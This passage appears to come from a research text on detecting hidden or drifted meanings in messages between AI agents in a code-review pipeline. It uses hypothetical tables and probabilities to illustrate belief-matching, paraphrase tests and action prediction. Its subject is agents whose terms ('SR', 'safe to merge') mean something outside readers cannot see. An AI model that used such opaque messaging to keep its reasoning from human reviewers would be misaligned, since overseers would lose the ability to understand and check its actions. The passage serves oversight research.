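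The belief-matching method can detect such changes if the analyst treats a suspicious English phrase as though it were foreign. Suppose half of all patches are good, and a reviewer agent writes "safe to merge" about 90% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. A listener who reads the phrase should put the chance that the patch is good at 53%. If human developers write the same words about 90% of good patches and 10% of bad ones, the chance is 90% when a human writes them. The mismatch between the two uses is 0.65 bits. The mismatch between the agent's phrase and a human comment that leaves the odds at 50/50, such as "review finished", is less than 0.01 bits, so "review finished" is the best translation of "safe to merge" in this team.

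Asking a language model to paraphrase the message would probably miss this. Given only the words, the model would say that the reviewer had found no serious problems, because that is what the phrase normally means. The fixer or merging agent may be acting on a different meaning. A paraphrase can also make an obscure message seem clearer than it is. If the model expands "SR" to "security review", the result is sensible English but wrong.

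The paraphrasing model should guess better if it sees many past messages, along with the patches and what happened next. The analyst can then test its paraphrases the way Denamganaï tested explanations. One reader tries to identify the fault in a patch from a paraphrase of that patch's comment, while another reader gets a paraphrase of a comment on a different patch. If both do equally well, the paraphrases contain nothing useful about the particular fault. The wrong options given to the readers should include close alternatives, such as a cache that goes stale after a timeout instead of a restart, because identifying the general topic is easy.

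### Predicting the action before seeing it

The operative meaning of a message shows in what the receiver does with it. A researcher can therefore ask people to predict the receiver's action from the message and compare their predictions with what happens. In the code-review pipeline, the check could go as follows:

1. The researcher saves the fixer's context just before it reads a comment, and prepares a replacement comment, which might reverse the original's conclusion as in Gong and colleagues' tests.
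2. A human developer who has not worked with the team reads the patch and one of the two comments, and estimates how likely the fixer is to take a specific action, such as clearing the cache. Another developer does the same with the other comment.
3. The researcher runs the fixer many times with each comment and counts how often it takes that action.

Suppose three comments on three different patches gave these results:

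| Comment | People's estimate: original | People's estimate: replacement | Fixer's action: original | Fixer's action: replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear the cache on startup" | 90% | 20% | 85% | 25% |
| "The cache is never cleared" | 90% | 20% | 85% | 80% |
| "SR" | 30% | 20% | 85% | 25% |

People expected the first comment to make the action 70 points more likely than its replacement would. The actual difference was 60 points, so the ordinary reading of this comment is a good guide to its effect.

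People also predicted the fixer's response to the second comment almost perfectly, but the fixer did nearly the same thing after that comment was replaced. It had probably found the fault by reading the patch. A check that only compared predictions with actions for the original comment would have counted this as successful communication.

"SR" had a large effect that people did not expect, so the fixer was using a meaning that the words do not convey to an outsider. If the people who made the estimates predicted better after reading the team's transcript, the missing meaning was probably in it.

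Estimating these differences reliably takes many runs of the fixer. With 20 runs per comment, the difference between 85% and 25% has a standard error of about 13 points.

A wrong prediction can also have causes other than a misunderstood message. The developers may not know what the fixer can do, or the fixer may understand the comment but fail to carry it out. To tell these causes apart, the researcher can describe the fault plainly to the fixer and see whether it makes the repair. The researcher can also ask another copy of the fixer which fault the original comment describes, as in the test with five readers. Its answer is a hypothesis about how the first copy read the comment, and the first copy's action is stronger evidence.

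Correct predictions can also be misleading, because different beliefs can lead to the same action, as in the hexagon example. A developer who thinks "SR" means "stale after a restart" will correctly predict the fixer's behaviour on every patch with that fault. Only a patch where the cache goes stale after a timeout will show that the agents use the term more broadly. The researcher should therefore include patches where the two meanings call for different repairs.

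Collecting predictions from people is expensive, so a language model from a different family than the agents may have to make most of them. Andreas and colleagues found that their simulated human listener agreed with real people 77% to 83% of the time, depending on the game, and a modern language model should do better.
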